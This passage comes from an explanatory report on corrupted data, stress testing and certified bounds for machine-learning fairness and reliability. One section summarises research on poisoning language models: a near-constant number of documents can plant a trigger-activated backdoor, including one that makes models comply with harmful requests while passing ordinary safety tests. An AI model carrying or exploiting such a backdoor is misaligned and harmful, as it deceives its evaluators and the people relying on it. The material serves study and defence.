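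More importantly, the classifiers in the reply are guaranteed to be fair only on the corrupted data. Their accuracy is measured on the true population, but a group's true acceptance rate can still differ from its recorded one by the amounts above, 9 points for a group of 10% and 34 for a group of 2%. So the reply shows that a fairness requirement need not make corrupted data much more damaging to accuracy, at least for demographic parity, but it does not show that the resulting decisions are fair. The remedy may also be unavailable in practice, since the developer must know each person's group and decide some cases by lottery.

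*Multigroup Robustness* (2024) proposes a guarantee that confines damage to the groups whose data the adversary altered. If a group's records are untouched, the average prediction for that group should stay close to what it would have been had all the data been clean. When there are only a few groups and they do not overlap, a developer can achieve this by training a separate model for each. The guarantee offers little to a small group whose own records are corrupted.

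### Poisoned language models

Language models first learn from enormous collections of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called *pretraining*. Researchers studying poisoning at this stage usually assumed that an adversary controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be a huge amount of text to corrupt, which suggested that larger models were safer.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each set, intended to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In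 this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish. They trained each combination three times, for 72 models in total.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 corrupted documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no noticeable protection.

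The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training. They planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Without the trigger, the models still refused harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the backdoor.

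A likely reason is that clean text does not contain the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model no examples that contradict the response it learned from the poisoned documents. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

The study covered only simple behaviours, and the number 250 may not hold for others. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into a usable assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that such backdoors can survive it. They also found that the effect is stronger in larger models, that it weakens sharply but does not vanish when a smaller share of the data is poisoned, and that ordinary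 capability tests do not reveal it.

Larger models may recover better from a different kind of poisoning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, with no trigger. After fine-tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%. These models were smaller than most of those in the other two studies. The type of behaviour may also matter, because a bias can show up in ordinary answers, where later training may correct it, while a backdoor stays inactive unless the trigger appears.

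Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would reach a training set. Most web pages offered no opportunity to plant text, and standard filters removed about 94% of the planted text that a web crawler picked up. Overall, about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. Such filtering greatly reduces any harm that depends on the planted text's share of the data, but it gives much less assurance against a backdoor, because an adversary who needs only a few hundred documents to get through can make more attempts.

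### What a claim about data quality can support

Developers sometimes support a claim about a system by describing its data, for example by saying that at least 99.9% of the records are sound. How well this supports the claim depends on whether the harm increases with the proportion of bad records or with their number.

A language model's general quality depends on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the pretraining text was corrupted, and compared how well each predicted clean text. The relative loss of quality approximately followed

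loss ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the corrupted share and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. The simplest theory predicts that a is 2. Corruption shifts the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε, but near the best settings for clean text a small shift hardly matters, so the loss grows only with the square of ε. Removing nine-tenths of the corruption would then remove 99% of the damage.

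In the experiments, a was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues suggest this is because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples. Limiting the influence of unusual examples makes a training method less exposed to corruption but loses some of that information. In a simplified mathematical model of this trade-off, a is below 2, so small amounts of corruption do more harm than the simplest theory predicts. Even so, the loss shrinks towards zero as the data get cleaner, so a developer's report of a very low corrupted share is a good reason to expect little general damage.

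The same report would be much weaker evidence about fairness unless it gave a figure for each group, because the corrupt records could all belong to one small group.

For backdoors, the overall percentage of clean training data is almost worthless as a guide. The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned was trained on data that were 99.9998% clean. Checking a random sample would not help much either. If the training documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there were about 260 million of them, and roughly one in a million was poisoned. An inspector would have to read about three million documents to have a 95% chance of coming across a poisoned one, and would then have to recognise it. By contrast, 300 verified records were enough in the lending example.

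Trusted test data can expose an unfair classifier but are of little use against a backdoor, because they are unlikely to contain the trigger. To rule out backdoors, a developer needs evidence of where the training documents came from and who could have changed them, or a way to search the trained model for behaviours that ordinary inputs do not reveal.

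## How is a stress test designed?

Trusted test data can expose an unfair classifier only if someone runs the right test on them. An ordinary test uses held-out records, a random sample set aside from the data collected to train the system, so it measures how well the system handles data like its training data. A *stress test* is an evaluation designed to falsify a stated expectation about how a system behaves. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains how to design such tests and why a good score on an ordinary test cannot replace them.

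### From an expectation to a test

A stress test starts with a *contract*, an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test could prove wrong. For example, the hospital with the pneumonia classifier could write that on X-rays from portable machines, the model refers patients with pneumonia at rates that differ by at most five percentage points between age groups. "The model copes with new equipment" would be too vague for a test to prove wrong.

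D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test. A *stratified* test splits an ordinary test set into groups and compares the results, as when they measured a skin-condition model's accuracy separately for each skin type. A *shifted* test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a specific way. For example, they tested an eye-disease detection model on photographs from a type of camera absent from its training data.

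A *contrastive* test compares a system's outputs on matched versions of one input. In one such test, language models scored how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". If a model does not associate doctors with either gender, the two scores should be equal.

Contrastive tests can detect changes that don't show up in an average. Suppose that brightening 1,000 X-rays turns 40 correct decisions into errors and 40 errors into correct decisions. Accuracy stays the same, but 80 decisions change. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found a related effect in 13 models that answer questions about images. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy even as it worsened how the models spread probability over the possible answers.

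### Underspecification

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many models that score alike on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at a rate of

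β − 1/D

per day. Suppose early case counts grow at a rate of 0.2. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 fit these counts, but so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. With the first pair, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the epidemic. With the second, it is less than 5%. The early data cannot settle which pair is right, so the forecast depends on arbitrary details, such as the values from which the fitting program starts its search.

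Neural networks have far more parameters than this, and many different settings can fit the same training data. Which one a developer ends up with can depend on the *random seed*, a number that determines random choices in training such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. This suggests a way to detect underspecification:

1. Train several copies of a model, changing only the seed.
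2. Confirm that the copies score almost the same on the ordinary test.
3. Run the stress test on every copy and compare the results.

Before they attribute a spread in the stress-test results to underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues check that the spread is large, that the ordinary scores do not predict it, and that it reflects real differences between the copies, beyond what chance would produce in a small test set.

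They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, and 30 copies of a larger one that had already been trained on 300 million other images. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test | Standard classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
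| Severely altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The larger classifier was much more accurate on every stress test, but accuracy still varied among its copies up to about 20 times as much as it did on ordinary photographs. So better average robustness does not guarantee that another copy will be as robust as the average.

### Kidney warnings and gender stereotypes

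One medical case study concerns a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours in advance. It was trained on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. For many uses, the model should rely on patients' physiology and not on hospital routine, which varies between hospitals and over time. The timing of blood tests is largely a matter of routine, since most patients are tested in the morning and staff order extra tests for patients they are worried about.

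D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 copies of a model, with five seeds for each of three network designs. They then altered the test records by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. For predictions made between midnight and 6 a.m., the difference between the best and worst copies grew from 1.2 to 2.0 points on a measure that combines precision with the true positive rate. The scores fell by only about two points.

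Individual decisions revealed more. The researchers compared two copies that differed only in their seed, on early-morning records altered to look like afternoon ones:

| Change in decision | First copy | Second copy | Both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning withdrawn | 1,400 | 1,206 | 423 |
| Warning added | 394 | 764 | 103 |

These changes affected only about half a percent of those records. But the affected records mostly differed from copy to copy, so the seed partly determined who would lose a warning. The model did not need the recorded time to score well, since a copy trained without it did slightly better on the ordinary test than any of the 15. But removing that field did not remove the information, because the researchers could still predict the time of day from the new copy's internal features with 85% accuracy.

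The case study on gender stereotypes used 100 language models, made by training one design from scratch with five seeds and then adapting each result to the sentence-similarity task 20 times. All 100 did about equally well on that task, with scores that had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgements. For each occupation, D'Amour and colleagues measured how much more similar a model rated it to "a woman" than to "a man", and compared this difference with the actual share of women in the occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. Accuracy on the sentence-similarity task barely predicted this correlation, so a developer could have chosen a model with weaker stereotypes with little or no loss of accuracy.

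### Misleading data or an arbitrary choice?

A model can also fail a stress test because the wrong behaviour scores well on its training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training data, so ignoring them would have lowered the model's ordinary score. Retraining with another seed would probably produce the same fault, so the developer needs to change the data or the training objective.

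If the cause is underspecification, some copies may already behave well, and the developer needs another criterion for choosing among them. Both causes can operate at once. In the kidney study, far more decisions changed in both copies than chance would produce, which suggests a shared weakness as well as an arbitrary one. Agreement between copies does not rule out underspecification, because changing the seed produces only some of the models that would fit the data.

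*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) recommends deliberately searching for fairer models among equally accurate ones. Averaging the copies' predictions is an alternative, but the bad copies weaken the result. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average of all 50 standard classifiers did worse than the best single one. A developer who chooses the copy with the best stress-test result should test it again on fresh data, since part of its lead may be luck. The chosen copy may also not be the best one in other settings. The X-ray models with the smallest gaps in Boston were often not the fairest elsewhere.

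### Setting up the test

For the hospital, the work could proceed as follows:

1. List the plausible shifts. Radiologists might expect a new scanner, more portable X-rays, an outbreak or a change in who gets referred for imaging.
2. Choose data for each shift. Real X-rays from the portable machine are better evidence than old ones altered to look like them, although altered images make it possible to change one thing at a time.
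3. Before anyone sees results, write down the measure, the groups, the pass mark and the number of cases.
4. Test several seeds if the claim concerns a training method. If it concerns one finished model, test that model, and test it again after every update.
5. Report the number of cases and the range of uncertainty for each group, and the worst seed alongside the average.

The third step matters because a tester who can choose among many measures and groups after the test will usually find one that gives the desired answer. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) chose in advance their main measure and the result that would make them abandon it. They adapted a speech-recognition model to new recordings with six random seeds. On recordings like those used in training, the six copies' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On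 Common Voice, a public collection of other recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the copy that did best on the familiar recordings did worst.

A confidence interval from a single copy does not include the variation between seeds. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate on another dataset, the usual 95% interval was 1.76 points wide, but the error rates of the six copies spanned 4.68 points. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged a test set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the confidence interval for the gap between accents became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds hardly changed.

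The number of seeds needed to compare two training methods follows from a standard formula:

seeds per method ≈ 16 × (σ / d)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and d is the smallest difference the tester wants to detect. The formula gives the number of seeds needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Ginjala and colleagues measured fairness between ethnic groups as the highest group error rate divided by the lowest. For this ratio σ was 0.278, so detecting a difference of 0.5 would take five seeds. Between accents σ was 1.219, so detecting the same difference would take 94 seeds, more than anyone is likely to train. They warn that these numbers are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because they estimated σ from six copies.

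Even with the model and test data fixed, a result near the pass mark can change with the computer that runs the test. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) audited a language model that predicted whether people were employed. With full-precision arithmetic, the demographic parity gap between men and women was 5.7 points, so the model failed a limit of five. With a compressed number format that developers often use to save computing power, the gap was 4.2 points and the model passed. The compressed format also raised the share of people classified as employed from 45% to 54%.

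Smaller changes in arithmetic changed some individual decisions but none of the verdicts in the tests planned beforehand. Whenever a setup changed a verdict at the planned cut-offs, the confidence interval had already included the pass mark. Testers should therefore use the same setup as the deployed system, and call a result undecided when its interval includes the pass mark.

### Small groups and many groups

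If a system misses 5 of the 50 sick patients in one group, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. With 100 misses among 1,000 sick patients, the interval runs from about 8% to 12%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. Only sick patients count as cases here, because a system cannot miss a disease in someone who doesn't have it.

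A tester needs about 680 sick patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10% miss rate in one group and a 15% miss rate in another. If 30% of patients are sick, that means testing about 2,300 patients per group.

The rule for passing matters as much as the pass mark. Suppose the highest acceptable miss rate is 15%. If a group fails only when its whole confidence interval lies above 15%, a system that misses 10 of 50 sick patients will pass, so this rule makes it easier for a poor system to pass with a small sample. A stricter rule requires the whole interval to lie below 15%, which allows at most two misses among 50 sick patients. A system whose true miss rate is an acceptable 10% would then pass only about 11% of the time with 50 sick patients, but almost always with 1,000. The stricter rule therefore gives the developer a reason to collect more data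 from small groups.

Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. Two sexes, four age bands and five racial categories make 40 combinations. If the system treats them all alike and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 87%, assuming the tests are independent. The worst-looking group will also look worse than it is. If each of the 40 groups has 50 sick patients and a true miss rate of 10%, the highest measured rate will typically be about 20%.

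The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 40 tests, each p-value must be below 0.00125 instead of 0.05, which roughly doubles the number of cases needed in each group. Ginjala and colleagues used the less strict *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it flags. The tester ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and flags the first k differences. Another approach, which Zhang and Chu attribute to Cherian and Candès, calculates limits that hold for all groups' disparities at once.

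The skin-condition study shows how easily a suggestive result can arise. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten copies of the model and found that accuracy on one skin type (798 cases) varied more between copies than random grouping would explain (p = 0.03). But they reported p-values for four skin types, and the result would not meet the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.0125. They call the analysis exploratory. They had only 109 cases of another skin type, too few to measure the variation reliably.

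A tester can reduce the number of comparisons by naming a few main groups in advance and searching the others for possible problems to confirm on new data. Dropping small combinations of groups would be worse, because it could hide harm to a subgroup such as Black women.

### Shift benchmarks

Public benchmarks save testers from collecting all their own data. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise, simulated weather and other everyday corruptions to ImageNet photographs. D'Amour and colleagues took their pixelated and altered-contrast images from ImageNet-C.

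*WILDS* (2020) uses data from real changes of setting. One of its ten datasets, Camelyon17, contains images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and researchers test tumour detectors on images from hospitals that supplied no training data. Some of its scores measure how a model performs for the group it serves worst. The score for a toxic-comment detector, for instance, is its lowest true positive or true negative rate for any of eight demographic identities mentioned in the comments. *Wild-Time* (2022) added seven datasets that change over time.

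A benchmark can stop measuring what its makers intended when training data changes. Web-scale training sets already contain blurred and compressed images, so the distortions in ImageNet-C are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) proposes six stranger distortions as a replacement, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles of other pictures or covering it with stickers. One model correctly classified 99.8% of ordinary photographs but only 24.6% of those with stickers. After training on the same distortions, it reached 67.4%. A high score can therefore mean that a model has already seen the test's distortions in training. Such unusual distortions test how a model handles unfamiliar images in general, but reveal little about how it would handle a specific change, such as a hospital's new scanner.

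Corruption tests have also spread to newer kinds of model. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 133 image alterations to models that answer questions about pictures. How bad an image looked did not reliably predict how much accuracy fell. Severe darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while the mildest level of one kind of blur lowered it by 8.1. The largest single drop was 34 points. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers eight types of medical imaging. In its tests, performance on questions about images fell by less than 20% for specialised medical models but by 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model.

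Like Camelyon17, PathoROB tests models on tissue images from different hospitals. It covers 28 types of tissue or disease from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Its main score measures whether a model's internal features group images by biology or by the hospital that made them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 and that none was fully robust. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training raised several models to about 0.9. The score measures features rather than diagnoses, so a hospital would still need to count a model's diagnostic errors on its own patients.

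D'Amour and colleagues suggest that building stress tests well for a particular use may be more valuable than having a standard set of benchmarks. Later evidence from medicine supports this. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), models with similar leaderboard scores had substantially different results on five stress tests, such as removing the image or changing the format of a question.

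### What a pass leaves open

Passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues gave 100 language models that differed only in their random seeds tests that included misspelled words, irrelevant phrases and arithmetic. A model's result on one test usually had little relation to its results on the others. The image classifiers showed the same pattern across different corruptions. A model that passes a severe test can also fail a milder one of a different kind, as the darkened and blurred pictures show.

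Passing a stress test is evidence only about the model version tested, since the same model retrained with a new random seed can fail. The result is also only as reliable as the test labels, and average performance across the shifts the testers chose is little evidence of how the model handles deliberate attacks.

The largest gap is in the list of contracts. D'Amour and colleagues examined how the kidney model used the time of day because critics had already questioned whether it had learned physiology, not because of anything in its ordinary test scores.

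## Can a claim be guaranteed for every shift within a limit?

A stress test covers only the shifts that its designers thought of. Another approach is to set a limit on how far the data may shift and prove that the claim holds for every shift within it. Researchers call such a proof a *certificate*. Someone still has to choose the limit, but without needing to predict which shift will happen.

### Limiting how common any case can become

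The simplest limit applies to the *density ratio*, which is how many times more common a kind of case is in use than in the test. Let P(x) be the share of test cases that are of kind x, Q(x) their share in use, and f(x) the chance that the system fails on one of them. If Q(x) is never more than Λ times P(x), then

failure rate in use = Σ Q(x) × f(x) ≤ Σ Λ × P(x) × f(x) = Λ × p

where Σ means a sum over all kinds of case and p is the failure rate in the test population. The proof assumes that f(x) stays the same, which rules out concept shift.

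A finite number of tests cannot determine the failure rate p exactly. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no failures. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If 3,000 tests all pass, the bound is about 0.1%.

Suppose that every case in use comes from a subgroup that made up 5% of the test population. Those cases are 20 times as common as they were in testing, so Λ is 20 and the failure rate is at most 2%. The subgroup would supply about 150 of the 3,000 test cases, so a bound calculated from those cases alone would be the same, at 3/150, or 2%. But the density ratio bound covers every subgroup of at least 5% at once, including those nobody thought to define, with no correction for multiple comparisons.

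Stronger guarantees require far more tests. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1% in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of the total, a developer would need about 60,000 tests without a failure. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined eight sets of test prompts for language models, and the largest had 2,100 prompts. One widely used set has 520. A model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of such prompts would have a 59% chance of passing all 520.

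The rule of three also assumes independent tests, but many prompts are paraphrases of one another. Kaur suggests a rough correction of dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of paraphrases and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts count as only about 880 independent ones. The bound for a 5% subgroup then rises from 2% to nearly 7%.

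Testing gives no bound on the failure rate for cases absent from the test population, because the density ratio is infinite and the system could fail every time. If such cases make up a share ε of the cases in use, the lowest bound a developer can guarantee on the overall failure rate is ε + Λ × p. For example, if all the test questions were in English and a tenth of users write in other languages, no number of English tests can bring that bound below 10%.

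This gap is a practical problem. Kaur found that, by two measures of textual similarity, prompts in two public test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries reflect ordinary use, so the test prompts may be closer to what attackers write. Some guarantees are much narrower still. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound the chance that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. Their bound accounts for randomness in the model's answers, but it does not carry over to a reworded prompt. In one example, it did not even carry over from a lower randomness setting, where they saw no harmful answers, to a higher one, where they saw four.

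### The average over the worst cases

When failures are common, multiplying by Λ soon gives a useless answer. The hospital's pneumonia classifier misses 20% of sick patients, so with a Λ of 5 the bound is 100%. A miss rate that high would require a subgroup made up entirely of the patients whom the classifier misses. A more realistic guarantee considers only subgroups that people can describe, for example by age and type of X-ray machine. Suppose the hospital's sick patients look like this:

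| Kind of patient | Share of sick patients | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65, fixed machine | 50% | 10% |
| 65 or over, fixed machine | 30% | 20% |
| Under 65, portable machine | 15% | 40% |
| 65 or over, portable machine | 5% | 60% |

With a Λ of 5, the worst possible shift puts all the weight on the worst fifth of patients, those X-rayed with portable machines. Their average miss rate is 45%. Financial analysts use the same quantity, the average over the worst share α of cases, to measure the risk of large losses, and call it *conditional value at risk*. Here α is 1/Λ. The improvement from 100% to 45% depends on the miss rate for each kind of patient staying the same.

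Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, apply this measure to any set of attributes, including continuous ones such as age. If μ is the failure rate for people with given attributes, the worst-case average is the smallest value, over all numbers η, of

η + average of max(μ − η, 0) / α

A computer therefore only has to search for one number instead of comparing every possible subgroup. In the example, η = 40% gives 40% + (5% × 20%)/20% = 45%. With many attributes, few people share the same combination, so a second model has to estimate μ, and errors in that model can make the bound wrong.

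An auditor can also fix the highest acceptable failure rate and find the smallest α that meets it. If the hospital can accept a miss rate of 30%, the smallest α is 50%, because the miss rate for the worst half of its sick patients is exactly 30%. The hospital can claim a miss rate of at most 30% for any subgroup, defined by age and machine, that makes up at least half of its sick patients, but not for every smaller subgroup.

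When Li and colleagues tested models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the prediction error for the worst 5% of patients was as much as six times the average. They also compared four satellite image classifiers that had almost the same accuracy (59% to 61%) on images from 2013 and earlier. Applying the worst-case measure to only those images, they picked a model based on CLIP, which then did best on images from 2016 to 2018. Its accuracy on the later images from Africa was still only 38%, compared with 31% to 33% for the others.

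### Limiting the total change

The density ratio bound depends on whichever kind of case grows most. A *divergence* instead combines the changes in all kinds of case into one number. One example is the variance V of the density ratio across the test population, which is zero if nothing has changed. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* uses V to bound demographic parity. If a classifier accepts a share a of a group in the test, then

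change in the group's acceptance rate ≤ √(a × (1 − a) × V)

The change in a group's average decision equals the covariance between the density ratio and the classifier's decisions within that group, so it cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. The gap between two groups can grow by at most the sum of their changes.

The vaccination campaign described earlier is a test case for the bound. Sick patients in group B became a third as common and healthy ones 1.29 times as common, which makes V about 0.19. With an acceptance rate of 31%, the bound allows a change of up to 20 points, and the actual change was 14 points.

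A limit on prevalence alone gives a better bound because it permits fewer kinds of shift. The acceptance rate changes linearly with prevalence, so the bound here is exactly 14 points. But the bound on the gap does not account for the direction of each group's change. If the campaign had lowered prevalence by 20 points in both groups, the bound would allow a gap of 28 points, although the true gap would still be zero.

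*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* compares both bounds with census data on the incomes of 1.6 million Americans. For models moved from one state to another, the variance bound on demographic parity was useful only for some of the classifier's cut-offs. For models trained on 2014 data and used in 2018, the prevalence bound overestimated the change in the gap but had the right order of magnitude. Neither shift fully satisfied the assumptions behind its bound, so these results are evidence that the bounds can work as approximations, but they don't show that the bounds are guaranteed to hold for census data.

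Another common measure is the *Hellinger distance* H, defined by

H² = 1 − Σ √(P(x) × Q(x))

The Hellinger distance runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no cases in common. Unlike the density ratio, it remains finite when new kinds of case appear. A limit of 0.1 allows up to 2% of the cases in use to be entirely new, and a guarantee has to hold even if the system fails on all of them. Within this limit, a failure rate of 0.1% could rise thirtyfold, to 3%, while one of 20% could rise only to 32%. A Hellinger limit that looks small can therefore be almost useless for a claim about rare harms.

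### Limiting how far cases move

Suppose a new scanner makes every X-ray slightly brighter. No image in use exactly matches one in the test, so the density ratio is infinite and the Hellinger distance is 1, even though the classifier's outputs may hardly change. The *Wasserstein distance* counts a slight brightening as a small shift, because it is the smallest average distance that cases would have to move to turn the test distribution into the one in use.

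If a model's expected loss can rise by at most L for each unit that an input moves, then a Wasserstein limit of δ gives

loss in use ≤ loss in the test + L × δ

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) builds a certificate of this type, taking L from a mathematical analysis of the model. The certificate assumes covariate shift, and the user has to supply δ.

Fairness measures need a different argument, because they count yes-or-no decisions, which can flip after a tiny movement. What matters is how many people are close to the decision boundary. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, show that if no case moves further than δ, then

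gap in use ≤ gap in the test + (share of people within δ of the boundary) / (share of people in the smaller group)

If 2% of patients are that close to the boundary and the two groups are equal in size, the gap in demographic parity can grow by at most 4 points. If the smaller group makes up 10% of patients, the gap can grow by up to 20 points, because all the patients near the boundary might belong to that group. For equal opportunity, the divisor is the share of all patients who are both sick and in the smaller group. At a prevalence of 30%, that share is 3%, so the gap can grow by at most 67 points. A finer version of the bound counts the patients near the boundary separately for each group.

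A limit on the average movement is harder to work with, because some people can move far if others stay put. The worst shift moves people close to the boundary, especially those in the smaller group, because each of them changes a rate by more. Ehyaei and colleagues compute this worst case and show that it can shrink slowly as the limit tightens. If there are people right up to the boundary and the limit applies to the average squared distance, cutting δ to an eighth only reduces the worst-case increase to about a quarter.

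They tested the method by training 10,000 classifiers on samples of 1,000 records from a dataset of home credit applications. The worst-case gap usually exceeded the true gap, as it should. But they calculated the true gap from the full dataset the samples came from, so the experiment shows protection against sampling error but gives little evidence about a new population.

These fairness certificates also exclude changes in prevalence. Ehyaei and colleagues treat a person's group and outcome as fixed, so every shift they permit keeps the same prevalence in each group. *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification* (2020) makes a similar restriction, citing earlier findings that it removes unrealistic distributions. The restriction tightens the bounds, but they no longer cover a vaccination campaign that changes prevalence even slightly. Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto (2021), in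 *Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints*, also consider limits that allow groups and outcomes to change, to guard against errors in recording them.

### A certificate from four error rates

In *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2022) calculate the worst average error over populations that are within a Hellinger distance ρ of the original data and have the same prevalence in every group. They require equal prevalence because a classifier can then satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds at the same time, so any remaining unfairness is due to the classifier.

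The calculation starts by dividing people by group and outcome. Suppose the hospital's groups are equally large, prevalence is 30% in group A and 10% in group B, and the classifier misses more of group B's sick patients because their cases are milder:

| | Share of patients | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, sick | 15% | 20% |
| Group A, healthy | 35% | 10% |
| Group B, sick | 5% | 40% |
| Group B, healthy | 45% | 10% |

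The average error is 13%. In a population with equal prevalence, the share of each cell is simply the group's share k times the share r of people with that outcome. If patients within each cell stay the same, the certificate is the largest possible value of

Σ k × r × (the cell's error rate)

subject to the Hellinger limit, which becomes

Σ √(original share × k × r) ≥ 1 − ρ²

With two groups and two outcomes, the only unknowns are group A's share of patients and the overall prevalence. For a ρ of 0.2, the largest average error is about 19%, which occurs when group B grows to 57% of patients and prevalence rises to 40% in both groups. For a ρ below about 0.09 there is no certificate, because the two groups' prevalences at the hospital differ so much that no population with equal prevalences is within that distance. This failure comes from the patient population and would occur even with a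 perfect classifier, although Kang and colleagues interpret it as a sign that a model trained on the data is likely to be unfair.

The 19% certificate does not bound a fairness gap either. In every population it covers, the classifier catches 80% of sick patients in group A and 60% in group B, so equal opportunity fails by 20 points. Kang and colleagues do prove a bound on fairness gaps, but it requires limiting the error rate in each cell separately. If no cell's error rate exceeds ε, neither demographic parity nor equalized odds can fail by more than ε in a population with equal prevalence. For the hospital, ε is 40%, twice the actual gap in equal opportunity.

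The calculation is harder when the patients within a cell can change too. Kang and colleagues bound each cell's new error using the average and variance of its old error. They then divide the possible values of k and r into a grid and bound the worst result in each part. The final bound is valid but may be higher than necessary.

They tried both versions on six datasets, including UCI Adult and COMPAS, with a small neural network for each. They also generated 30,000 random populations with equal prevalence for each kind of shift. When only the cells' shares changed, the certificate was usually close to the worst error among those populations. It was looser when the people within cells could change as well. Requiring the groups to be closer in size tightened it. Since the researchers built these populations to satisfy the certificate's conditions, the experiment shows how tight the certificate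 is, but not whether future populations will meet them.

### Where does the limit come from?

The most serious objection to these guarantees is that someone chooses the limit rather than observing it. Li and colleagues complain that researchers often choose its form for mathematical convenience, and that the result is hard to interpret. A hospital manager could reasonably judge whether one kind of patient might become five times as common, but has no obvious way to judge whether a Hellinger distance of 0.2 is realistic.

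One response is to report how large a shift the claim can withstand, just as a sensitivity analysis can report what share of wrong records a result can withstand. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer who can tolerate a failure rate of 1% can say that the claim holds unless some kind of case becomes more than ten times as common. Readers can then compare that figure with what they know about likely shifts. Li and colleagues also suggest basing α on a real group. In the warfarin data, they wanted to protect patients aged 50 or over of every race, so they set α to 5%, the share of the smallest such group.

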